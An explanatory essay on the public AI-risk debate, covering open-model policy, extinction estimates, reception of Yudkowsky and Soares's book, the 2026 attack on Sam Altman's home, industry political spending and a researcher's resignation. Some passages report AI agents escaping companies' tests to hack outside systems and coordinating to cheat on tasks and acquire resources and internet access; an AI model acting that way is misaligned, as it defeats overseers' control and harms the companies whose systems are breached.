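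His reasons for staying neutral were largely tactical. He expects open models to be used for serious crimes, and he expects governments to react after the first bad hacking attack or small AI-assisted poisoning, before anything much worse happens. He thinks fighting a determined coalition before then would use up all the movement's political capital and still fail. A hostile superintelligence would give no such warning, so he would save the effort for preventing one. He concedes that bioterrorism might be an exception, because attacks are so rare that AI could become extremely useful to terrorists before anyone made a small attempt.

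### How the feared models turned out

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the first LLaMA, whose weights had appeared on a file-sharing network within days of its announcement. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, from Hawley's office, says they warned of serious questions about misuse but also called open-source software an extraordinary resource. Neither that model nor Llama 2 is known to have caused damage close to the billion dollars Ladish feared.

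Far stronger open models followed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched an OpenAI model in early 2025, fell behind new closed models within months, and then nearly caught up. Alexander puts the usual gap between open and closed models at about six months. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 escaped from companies' own tests and were not downloaded copies.

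In hindsight, a limit of 10^23 FLOP was far too low, and enforcing it would have greatly burdened researchers and businesses while adding little safety. But the case for some limit rests on newer models than Llama 2. Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and the harmlessness of a 2023 model is weak evidence about how dangerous those models will be.

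### The charge after SB 1047

The early proposals did political damage even though none became law. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that hostility to open source did much to turn e/acc from an online joke into an organised force. Opponents also kept using the open-source argument against milder bills. In June 2025 the AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, used it in a letter opposing New York's RAISE Act. But a company can supply the safety frameworks and incident reports that the signed act requires and still publish its model weights.

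By November 2026 some of the pressure for limits was coming from Republicans. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a report in which the chairs of two House committees called the adoption of Chinese open models by American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These limits would apply to who may use a model, not to publishing one, and the chairs want the United States to build more open models.

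## How did near-certainty of doom become a target for ridicule?

Yudkowsky argues for a worldwide ban, and for airstrikes to enforce it, because he is almost sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. When he first met one New York Times reporter, he put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. Few other people who have studied the question are that confident. Many critics with no interest in compute thresholds or licences have mocked the claim.

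### What the numbers refer to

The estimates below differ in what they measure as well as in size.

| Who | Estimate | When | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity, which he thought less likely than an asteroid doing so |
| AI researchers in a survey | 5% (median) | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years |
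| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | Over 10% | September 2026 | Human extinction within a decade |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% | July 2023 | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 50% | April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
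| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | October 2026 | Catastrophe, if someone creates superintelligence |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Undated | AI killing everyone |

Others besides Yudkowsky think doom is very likely. Hendrycks put the probability above 80% in 2023, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9% or higher. Andreessen puts it at zero. In the 2023 survey, the average answer was 14.4%, almost three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The typical respondent was far less worried than Yudkowsky but did not dismiss the danger.

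Christiano put the chance of extinction at only about 20%, though his overall figure of 50% sounds much gloomier than Bengio's 20%. Much of the rest covers futures in which people survive but have permanently spoiled their prospects. The time span matters just as much. Hubinger's 10% covers one decade. If the risk stayed the same for ten decades, humanity's chance of getting through the century would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, which makes the risk about 65%. Hubinger didn't say it would stay the same, but his figure clearly isn't just double the survey's 5%.

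Yudkowsky's number is also conditional. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, calls extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. Someone who put the chance of extinction in that case at 95%, but saw a 40% chance that governments would prevent anyone from building such a system, would put the overall risk at 57%.

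Bensinger and colleagues quote two different estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. He said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but he also put the existential threat at more than 50%. The higher figure is his own impression, while the lower one allows for the views of colleagues who disagree with him.

A sceptic quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said that people who give these estimates are offering their "gut feeling". That is largely fair, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Relying on gut feeling is a bigger problem for extreme estimates than for moderate ones. Raising the probability of doom from 95% to 99.5% cuts humanity's chance of survival by a factor of ten, and it is hard to see what evidence could support so fine a distinction.

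### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die. In their view, training does not let developers choose an AI's goals, and the goals it ends up with are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones. They expect a superintelligence to want resources that people need and to win the resulting conflict. They can't say how it would win, just as a chess player who is sure to lose to the program Stockfish can't predict the moves. They want much the same worldwide halt that Yudkowsky had called for in *Time*.

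The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). Total sales don't seem to be public. By June 2026 it was available in seven other languages, including Spanish and Japanese (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026). 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) mentions endorsements from former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and actor Mark Ruffalo. Steve Bannon and Whoopi Goldberg praised it too, and Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026.

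Some reviewers mocked the book. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual and said reading it was like being trapped with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. Gareth Watkins called it "not a serious book" in the New Statesman. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, accepted that its authors were earnest and not grifters but thought they were "just wrong".

Other reviewers objected mainly to the certainty. A sympathetic *Book review* on LessWrong amended the thesis to "everyone (probably) dies" and still concluded that building superintelligence under current conditions would be highly unwise. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, found things worrying, but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) argued that the thesis depends on unresolved questions. Steven Levy wrote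 in Wired that the scenarios felt too bizarre to be true, but he couldn't be sure they were wrong.

None of these four treats the danger as a joke. Their objections matter a lot for the book's proposal of a worldwide halt backed by force, which only a high probability of disaster would justify. They matter much less for a law requiring safety tests, which a risk of a few percent would justify. But the book argues that disaster is nearly certain, so a reader who doubts one step can dismiss it without considering what a smaller risk would justify.

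The title may also have put some people off. Williams (2026) called it hyperbolic in *Book review* and had not planned to read the book. LessWrong readers also argued about the title, and one defended it in *The title is reasonable*.

People who share much of the worry were often disappointed. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. Transformer's *Book Review* had hoped for a book that would jolt everyone awake, but said this was not that book. The reviewer in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* was not persuaded by the thesis and thought the authors had ignored crucial counterarguments, but would happily recommend the book to lay readers as the best available explanation of the basic case.

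*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares (as So8res) and Sabien, 2026), written a year after the book was published, describes AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. This is good evidence for one step of the book's argument, that training can produce systems that pursue aims their makers did not want. It is much weaker evidence that such systems would kill everyone, and weaker still that they almost certainly would.

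### The cult, and what would prove it wrong

Andreessen's June 2023 essay goes through five fears about AI, starting with extinction. He called that fear a category error and said that worry about AI risk had developed into a cult. He placed the cult in a long Western tradition of millenarian movements, which expect an imminent end of the world, and suggested that its members sound extreme because they have worked themselves into a frenzy, not because they know something others don't.

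The comparison to a cult has some basis. The movement has a founder whom many members revere, and it foresees either destruction or something like paradise, depending on whether people solve alignment. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) develops the point with section headings about a "prophet" and his "apostles". But the comparison explains at most why some people believe the claim. It fits Hinton and Bengio badly, since both had long careers in mainstream AI research before they began to warn of extinction. It also can't account for the 2023 survey, unless a large part of the field belongs to the movement.

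Andreessen also asked what would falsify the hypothesis. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) built an essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, around this objection. They are not neutral, since they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They choose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom, and complain that it relies on parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. A critic reposted the essay as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, with objections inserted in the text.

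Critics are right that nobody can test the final prediction and learn from the result. The same is true of Andreessen's estimate of zero risk, though, and a confident forecast of safety would be more dangerous to get wrong. People can test predictions about earlier steps, such as whether AI systems deceive their overseers and how fast they improve. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* made many forecasts of that kind. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. The forecasts were therefore testable and partly wrong, but even perfect accuracy would have supported only the claims about progress, not the claim about extinction.

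### Failed prophecies and strange people

Yudkowsky once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". David Shariatmadari cited this prediction in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), along with other predicted disasters that never came, from Malthus's population collapse to the Y2K computer bug. But he added that a person can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger "and still be right".

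Another problem with counting failed predictions of extinction is that nobody would be alive to count a correct one. But readers can still learn something about a forecaster from a dated prediction that failed. Anyone who was sure about 2010 and wrong should probably be less sure now, and readers have good reason to discount a 99.5% estimate from the same person.

In September 2026 the science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, extended the charge to people who work in AI generally. He said that most of their predictions had been wrong and that their jobs made them less reliable commentators. The record on recent AI progress doesn't support him. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected slower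 progress, and superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, had underestimated it by even more. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd's comparison covers how quickly AI improves and doesn't test predictions about whether it will kill anyone.

Other critics attacked the way AI safety researchers live. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) asks the reader to imagine a country that ignores drones falling on people's heads and pays "Drone Safety Researchers" to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs. These researchers share group houses and sex parties with the drone companies' staff. The essay then discusses the real AI safety community's Harry Potter fiction and private jargon.

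Most of this has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* gives the obvious reply that when a book says everyone is about to die, the only question that matters is whether it is correct. But Greenwood's satire raises a fair question about independence. If the public must rely on a small group of experts to check AI companies, it matters whether those experts live with the companies' employees. Transformer also reports that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major backer, and so helped start the race he now wants to stop.

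### Doom as a sales pitch

Critics on the left instead call warnings of extinction a form of advertising. This accusation became common in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning and Hubinger backed him. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour used the term "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that both feeds on hype and feeds it. The reasoning is that a machine that could destroy humanity must be worth a huge share of society's money. Seymour thought Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said, and that the belief gives them a reason to keep building, since someone less careful would otherwise build such a machine first.

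Andreessen had made a similar argument from the other side three years earlier. He borrowed John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin, and applied it to people who build AI while warning about it.

The charge that warnings of doom are marketing has some force against executives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, made the case to Fortune's business readers in October. The charge doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who sells no AI and wants to close the industry down. Coxon denied it, telling readers "This is not a marketing stunt". According to The Washington Times (2026), he said that executives and senior researchers tone down their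 language for the press and express more fear in private. AI stocks also fell during that week of warnings, which counts against the charge, although share prices move for many reasons.

Critics often add that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) called it a "highly convenient" way for companies to avoid those harms, whatever the executives believe. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argued that the companies themselves were the greater threat, mainly to the environment. Jacobin published a reply from the left the day after it ran Seymour's article. The reply, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), argued that the left must not ignore the dangers, and should use unions and regulation against them without dismissing whistleblowers.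 Lennard's own examples suggest that the distraction was limited, since opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing at the same time. Researchers have tested experimentally whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms, and a later section covers the results.

Seymour also rejected the conclusion itself, arguing that a language model has no goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does. In his view, a "goal" is just a researcher's description of the model's regular outputs, so it can't cause the model to form new goals such as self-preservation. This develops Andreessen's claim that software wants nothing, and the same reply applies, since a chess program wins without wanting to.

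### Did a moderate number help?

Critics mocked people who put the chance of doom at 10% or 20%, not just those who were nearly certain of it. Axios reported that many people treated Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, ran a piece about Coxon under the headline *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses*.

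Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (November 2026) compared Hubinger's post with one by Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who put the chance of AI misalignment ending normal life within a year at perhaps 20%. Wennerberg thought Hubinger had announced possible extinction in the tone of a fun fact, while Shlegeris and the report he was discussing had obscured the threat with dry qualifiers. Wennerberg found the Stop AI protesters, whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", at least clear. When Wennerberg asked at a talk by Marx why people worried about extinction and people fighting data centers had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed.

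People were laughing at the conclusion, as they had been at the White House in 2023. Someone who gives a moderate estimate also has to explain something Yudkowsky never does, which is why anyone would keep building a technology with a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody. Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety giving those odds for the next generation of aircraft. But Hubinger works for a company that builds the technology, so the reaction to him can't show how the public would treat the same estimate from an outsider such as Yudkowsky. Axios also found that people outside the laboratories increasingly heard such numbers as a safety alarm, so ridicule was only part of the response.

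No published experiment seems to have tested whether people find an AI warning more credible at 99% than at 10%. Research on other subjects suggests that confidence helps until the speaker makes a mistake. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors initially found confident witnesses more believable. But after learning that a witness had gotten a minor detail wrong, they trusted him less if he had been sure of it than if he had admitted doubt. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range around a statistic reduced people's trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal caveats reduced it more. If these findings hold for AI, advocates would lose little trust by giving a range such as 10–20%, and Yudkowsky's forecast about 2010 would hurt his credibility more because he had sounded so sure.

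## How was AI risk rhetoric blamed for the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home?

In April 2026, critics said that warnings of human extinction from AI had helped inspire an attempt to murder Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### The attack and the case

According to FBI agent Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. the same man reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and reported finding incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document on him.

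The document had three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", the writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he "must lead by example". He also listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a version to people at his former college that day.

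Federal prosecutors charged the suspect with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. California prosecutors brought eight more charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May, and a judge denied him bail later that month, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

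At the bail hearing, the prosecutor said the defendant had spent weeks arranging a car, a gun, ammunition and kerosene. The defense lawyer said he was a community college student and pizzeria worker with no criminal record, whose mental health had declined and who had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but put public safety first. Both accounts could be true, since people with psychosis can make plans.

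By July, his lawyer was saying he had been in acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is court-ordered treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but that his lawyers were not seeking it for now. The case had not yet gone to trial, and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

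In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US attorney said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the suspect meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) gives the quotation without that condition.

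### The lockdown of November 2025

OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices five months earlier because of Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. The group said Kirchner had assaulted another member who refused him access to its funds, and had renounced nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and told the police it was worried. He then missed a court hearing over an earlier protest at OpenAI, and on 21 November members found his home unlocked and empty.

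*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reported that the company told employees to stay inside that day, and that he might have bought weapons, according to a police radio recording. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

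If the allegations are true, this episode is more awkward for the movement than the firebombing, because Kirchner had co-founded a protest group and was not a stranger on its forum. However, his own group reported him. PauseAI's American branch had earlier parted with him and his co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to break the law in protests. "I kicked them out," its director, Holly Elmore, told Goldman.

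### The suspect's links to protest groups

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role in the group and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, then stopped because investigators might need them.

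These figures come from PauseAI, which has an obvious interest in distancing itself from the suspect. But reporters have seen some of his messages. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." That looks ominous now, though a campaigner could have written the same words about a petition. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reported that he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and that his tone hardened over time.

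He also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said that someone answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

Both groups condemned the attack and argued that organised, peaceful protest makes such attacks less likely, because it gives frightened people something else to do and someone to urge restraint. That is plausible, but this case doesn't support it much. Moreno-Gama found two peaceful groups but took part only in their forums. If the charges are true, a warning from one group and a refusal from the other evidently did not change his mind.

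### Can a warning radicalise people without calling for violence?

Two days after the attack, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "the doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, blamed "incendiary rhetoric" without naming a side, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Fortune called the accused man "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in a headline.

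Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose list of safety groups Sacks had used, argued more carefully. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom". She said nobody should be surprised if someone goes to extremes when people like Yudkowsky insist that extinction is imminent. In her view, young, anxious followers looking for a purpose can become radicalised without anyone asking them to hurt people. She considered the November lockdown a warning sign that the movement had ignored.

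Someone who expects everyone they love to die soon may feel that breaking the law and going to prison matter little by comparison. The document's section on extinction is consistent with this explanation. But the section doesn't show who convinced the writer, and AI risk advocates were far from the only people making such claims.

Altman had given such warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and in 2025 he compared work on AI to the Manhattan Project. Hours after the firebombing, he published a post that also discussed a recent New Yorker investigation of him. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics",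 without explaining how to describe a threat to human existence in calmer terms.

Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, found the request hollow. The column also argued that people who think they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are less likely to turn to violence, yet OpenAI had lobbied against several such laws. If warnings of extinction radicalise people, the companies' own warnings should too, perhaps more so, since they come from the people building the technology.

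Very few people who hear the warnings become violent. Tens of thousands had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and police have publicly linked only a couple of people to threats motivated by fear of extinction. This doesn't refute Weiss-Blatt, because a warning could contribute to an attack even if it moved only one listener in a million towards violence.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, cautioned against lumping groups that want to destroy technology by force with those that want a pause or regulation. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and recommended talking to them. He said the Luddites, English textile workers who resisted machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

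Lubrano and Weiss-Blatt disagree less than they seem to, because he was defending organisations and she was mostly criticising a message. A peaceful organisation can spread a message that somebody else acts on. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, came close to accepting both points. He thought it inappropriate to blame the AI safety community, but said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be a continuing effort.

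### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

Yudkowsky replied to the accusations in an essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He repeats his 2023 point that laws rest on force, but adds that good laws use force that people can predict and avoid, and that comes from a short list of known sources. For example, people who pay their taxes know the police will not shoot them for tax evasion, but no one can predict or avoid a stranger with a firebomb in the same way.

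This distinction is sound, and it answers anyone who equates calling for a treaty with advocating arson. It works less well for the 2023 airstrike proposal, because a technician in a country outside the ban could obey every local law and still be in danger.

He also argues that private violence cannot work. A ban has to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California just as surely. No single person is essential to AI development either. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, he writes, Google would replace him, and if one company failed, others would buy its chips. Stopping one coal plant leaves a little less carbon in the air, but stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the same outcome slightly, not save 5% of humanity. Attacks also make the public and politicians less sympathetic to a movement.

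This argument makes restraint depend on a practical judgement, and Yudkowsky does this on purpose. He says he could appeal to his allies' morals, but that would not convince some readers, whereas the claim that violence fails should persuade everyone. But a person drawn to violence may dispute the facts. In the comments, one reader suggested that the attacker might have believed that removing Altman would gain time, and another that he hoped to frighten other executives. Yudkowsky concedes that there would be some delay, so his case also needs the claim about lost sympathy. A flat rule against attacking people, like PauseAI's, gives a person drawn to violence less to dispute.

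Another commenter objected that legitimate force need not come from a state, citing Parliament's war against Charles I, and others brought up the American Revolution. But Yudkowsky's claim about nonviolent movements was mainly about countries with functioning police, and opponents of AI in the United States can vote, sue and lobby.

Some people agree with him about violence but think international law would fail too. They point out that North Korea signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway, and that Russia invaded Ukraine after promising to respect its borders. Governments feared nuclear war because both sides would lose, whereas many expect the winner of an AI race to gain a decisive advantage. Chips are also harder to track than enriched uranium. A treaty might therefore restrain the most careful laboratories while dictatorships cheated, as the Soviet Union did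 with its secret biological weapons programme.

The North Korean example is weaker than it looks, because the country first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a delay that long could be very valuable with AI. The point about incentives is stronger, because no treaty will hold if the great powers would rather race. If that point is right, it weakens the hope of a treaty, which Yudkowsky offers desperate readers in place of violence. But it doesn't weaken his case against private violence, since one attacker certainly could not stop AI if governments together could not.

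Yudkowsky also complains that opponents invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centers. "Bombing" is at least a fair paraphrase, but it omits that states would carry out the bombing, and that omission matters more after an attack by a private individual than it did in 2023. He rejects the idea that advocates should keep quiet in case an unstable person is listening. He thinks leaders owe the public a clear plea for peace but can't guarantee that everyone will obey it.

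### Other sources of violence

Hostility to technology led to violence long before warnings about extinction from AI became common. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995 because he thought industrial society was destroying human freedom. In 2011 a Mexican group opposed to nanotechnology injured two professors with a parcel bomb.

Recent threats over AI have had several motives. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers". Residents who oppose data centers mostly complain about electricity bills and noise. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers.

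Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or companies in support of their beliefs. Lubrano adds that AI combines several older fears, including automated warfare and surveillance at work and at protests. An angry person could therefore target an AI company for many reasons besides fear of extinction.

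### What would show that rhetoric was to blame?

If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, it is good evidence that fear of extinction shaped the attack. To show that rhetoric caused the attack, investigators would also have to establish what he had read and whether he would have hurt someone without reading it. He had been on PauseAI's server for roughly two years, and his lawyer says he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures", so his fear alone did not make him violent for most of that time. Mental illness may have led him to act on a long-held fear, or it may have made him dangerous whatever he believed, with the fear determining only whom he attacked. His private messages and a full psychiatric evaluation might help distinguish these possibilities.

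Researchers could also check whether threats against AI companies increase more than threats over data centers after prominent warnings of extinction. But there are very few incidents to compare. If there were six a year on average, chance alone would produce nine or more in about 15% of years, so even a 50% increase would be weak evidence that the warnings had an effect.

No pollster seems to have asked the same people about AI regulation shortly before and after the attack. Most Americans were already pessimistic about AI, mainly because they worried about its effects on jobs and human relationships. Yudkowsky wrote that the violence had harmed his cause, but gave no figures. Illinois enacted its audit law three months after the attack, so the attack did not make regulation politically impossible, though it may have reduced support for the movement.

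## Who organised the charge of extremism, and did it work on voters and politicians?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who blamed "doomers" for the firebombing of Altman's home. Lehane had also helped to found Leading the Future, the network of political funds that opposes tougher AI laws. So some of the people who called AI risk advocates dangerous were also involved in spending millions of dollars on elections, and they could have raised that charge with voters. But in the race where they spent the most, they seem to have preferred other subjects.

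### The groups and their money

Alliance for the Future, a small advocacy group with roots in e/acc, was making the charge of extremism by 2024. Brian Chau, who ran it, published the essay that called the Center for AI Safety an extremist organization. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) describes the Alliance as a dark-money group, meaning it doesn't disclose its donors.

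Leading the Future has to be more open because it is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must report its donors. When it launched in August 2025, its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said they were up against a "vast force" that wanted to slow down AI and keep American workers from benefiting, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In that statement, they described their opponents as powerful rather than deranged, and they didn't use the word "doomer" or quote any advocate.

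At its launch, the group promised $100 million. By February 2026 Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, Brockman and other technology leaders had given $50 million (Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026)). In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left, together about half of what the group had promised. It had received no donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff objected, and an aide to the investor Ron Conway said that Conway regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin's newsletter, Transformer, is not neutral here, since its reporting helped to provoke the staff's objections, but the totals come from official filings.

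Leading the Future also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which pays for advocacy. The newsletter Obsolete reports that marketing agencies acting for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. The videos were supposed to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans' safety, so here too the operatives chose a message other than an attack on "doomers".

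A more serious allegation is that Leading the Future funded fake social media accounts that posed as its opponents and called for violence. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* attributes this finding to an investigation by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Johnston. If this is true, industry money paid for some of the extremism that people saw online. But the Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, and it is careless about details. For example, it says that OpenAI and the data company Palantir fund the super PAC, when the donors were OpenAI's president and a Palantir co-founder. Build American AI also works through outside agencies, and a payment to an agency would not prove that anyone at Leading the Future had approved the posts.

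David Sacks used the word "doomer" while he held a White House post. In October 2025 he and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), safety groups said that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics. By April 2026 Sacks had left the government and started his own AI super PAC.

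Sacks still had influence. When the White House planned an executive order on AI in May 2026, he and others intervened to stop it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #170*, but they only delayed it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that within weeks Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and gave the government early access to them.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

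On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". He expected that superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains the argument behind the slogan. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who see the danger keep working because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon the next day. Besides giving his estimate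 of over 10%, he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

The Associated Press reported in *Gambling with our lives* (Fortune, 2026) that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 25 September Johnston counted 173 million views. One person can view a post several times, so the audience was probably smaller than that, but it was still very large for an almost unknown technical researcher. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

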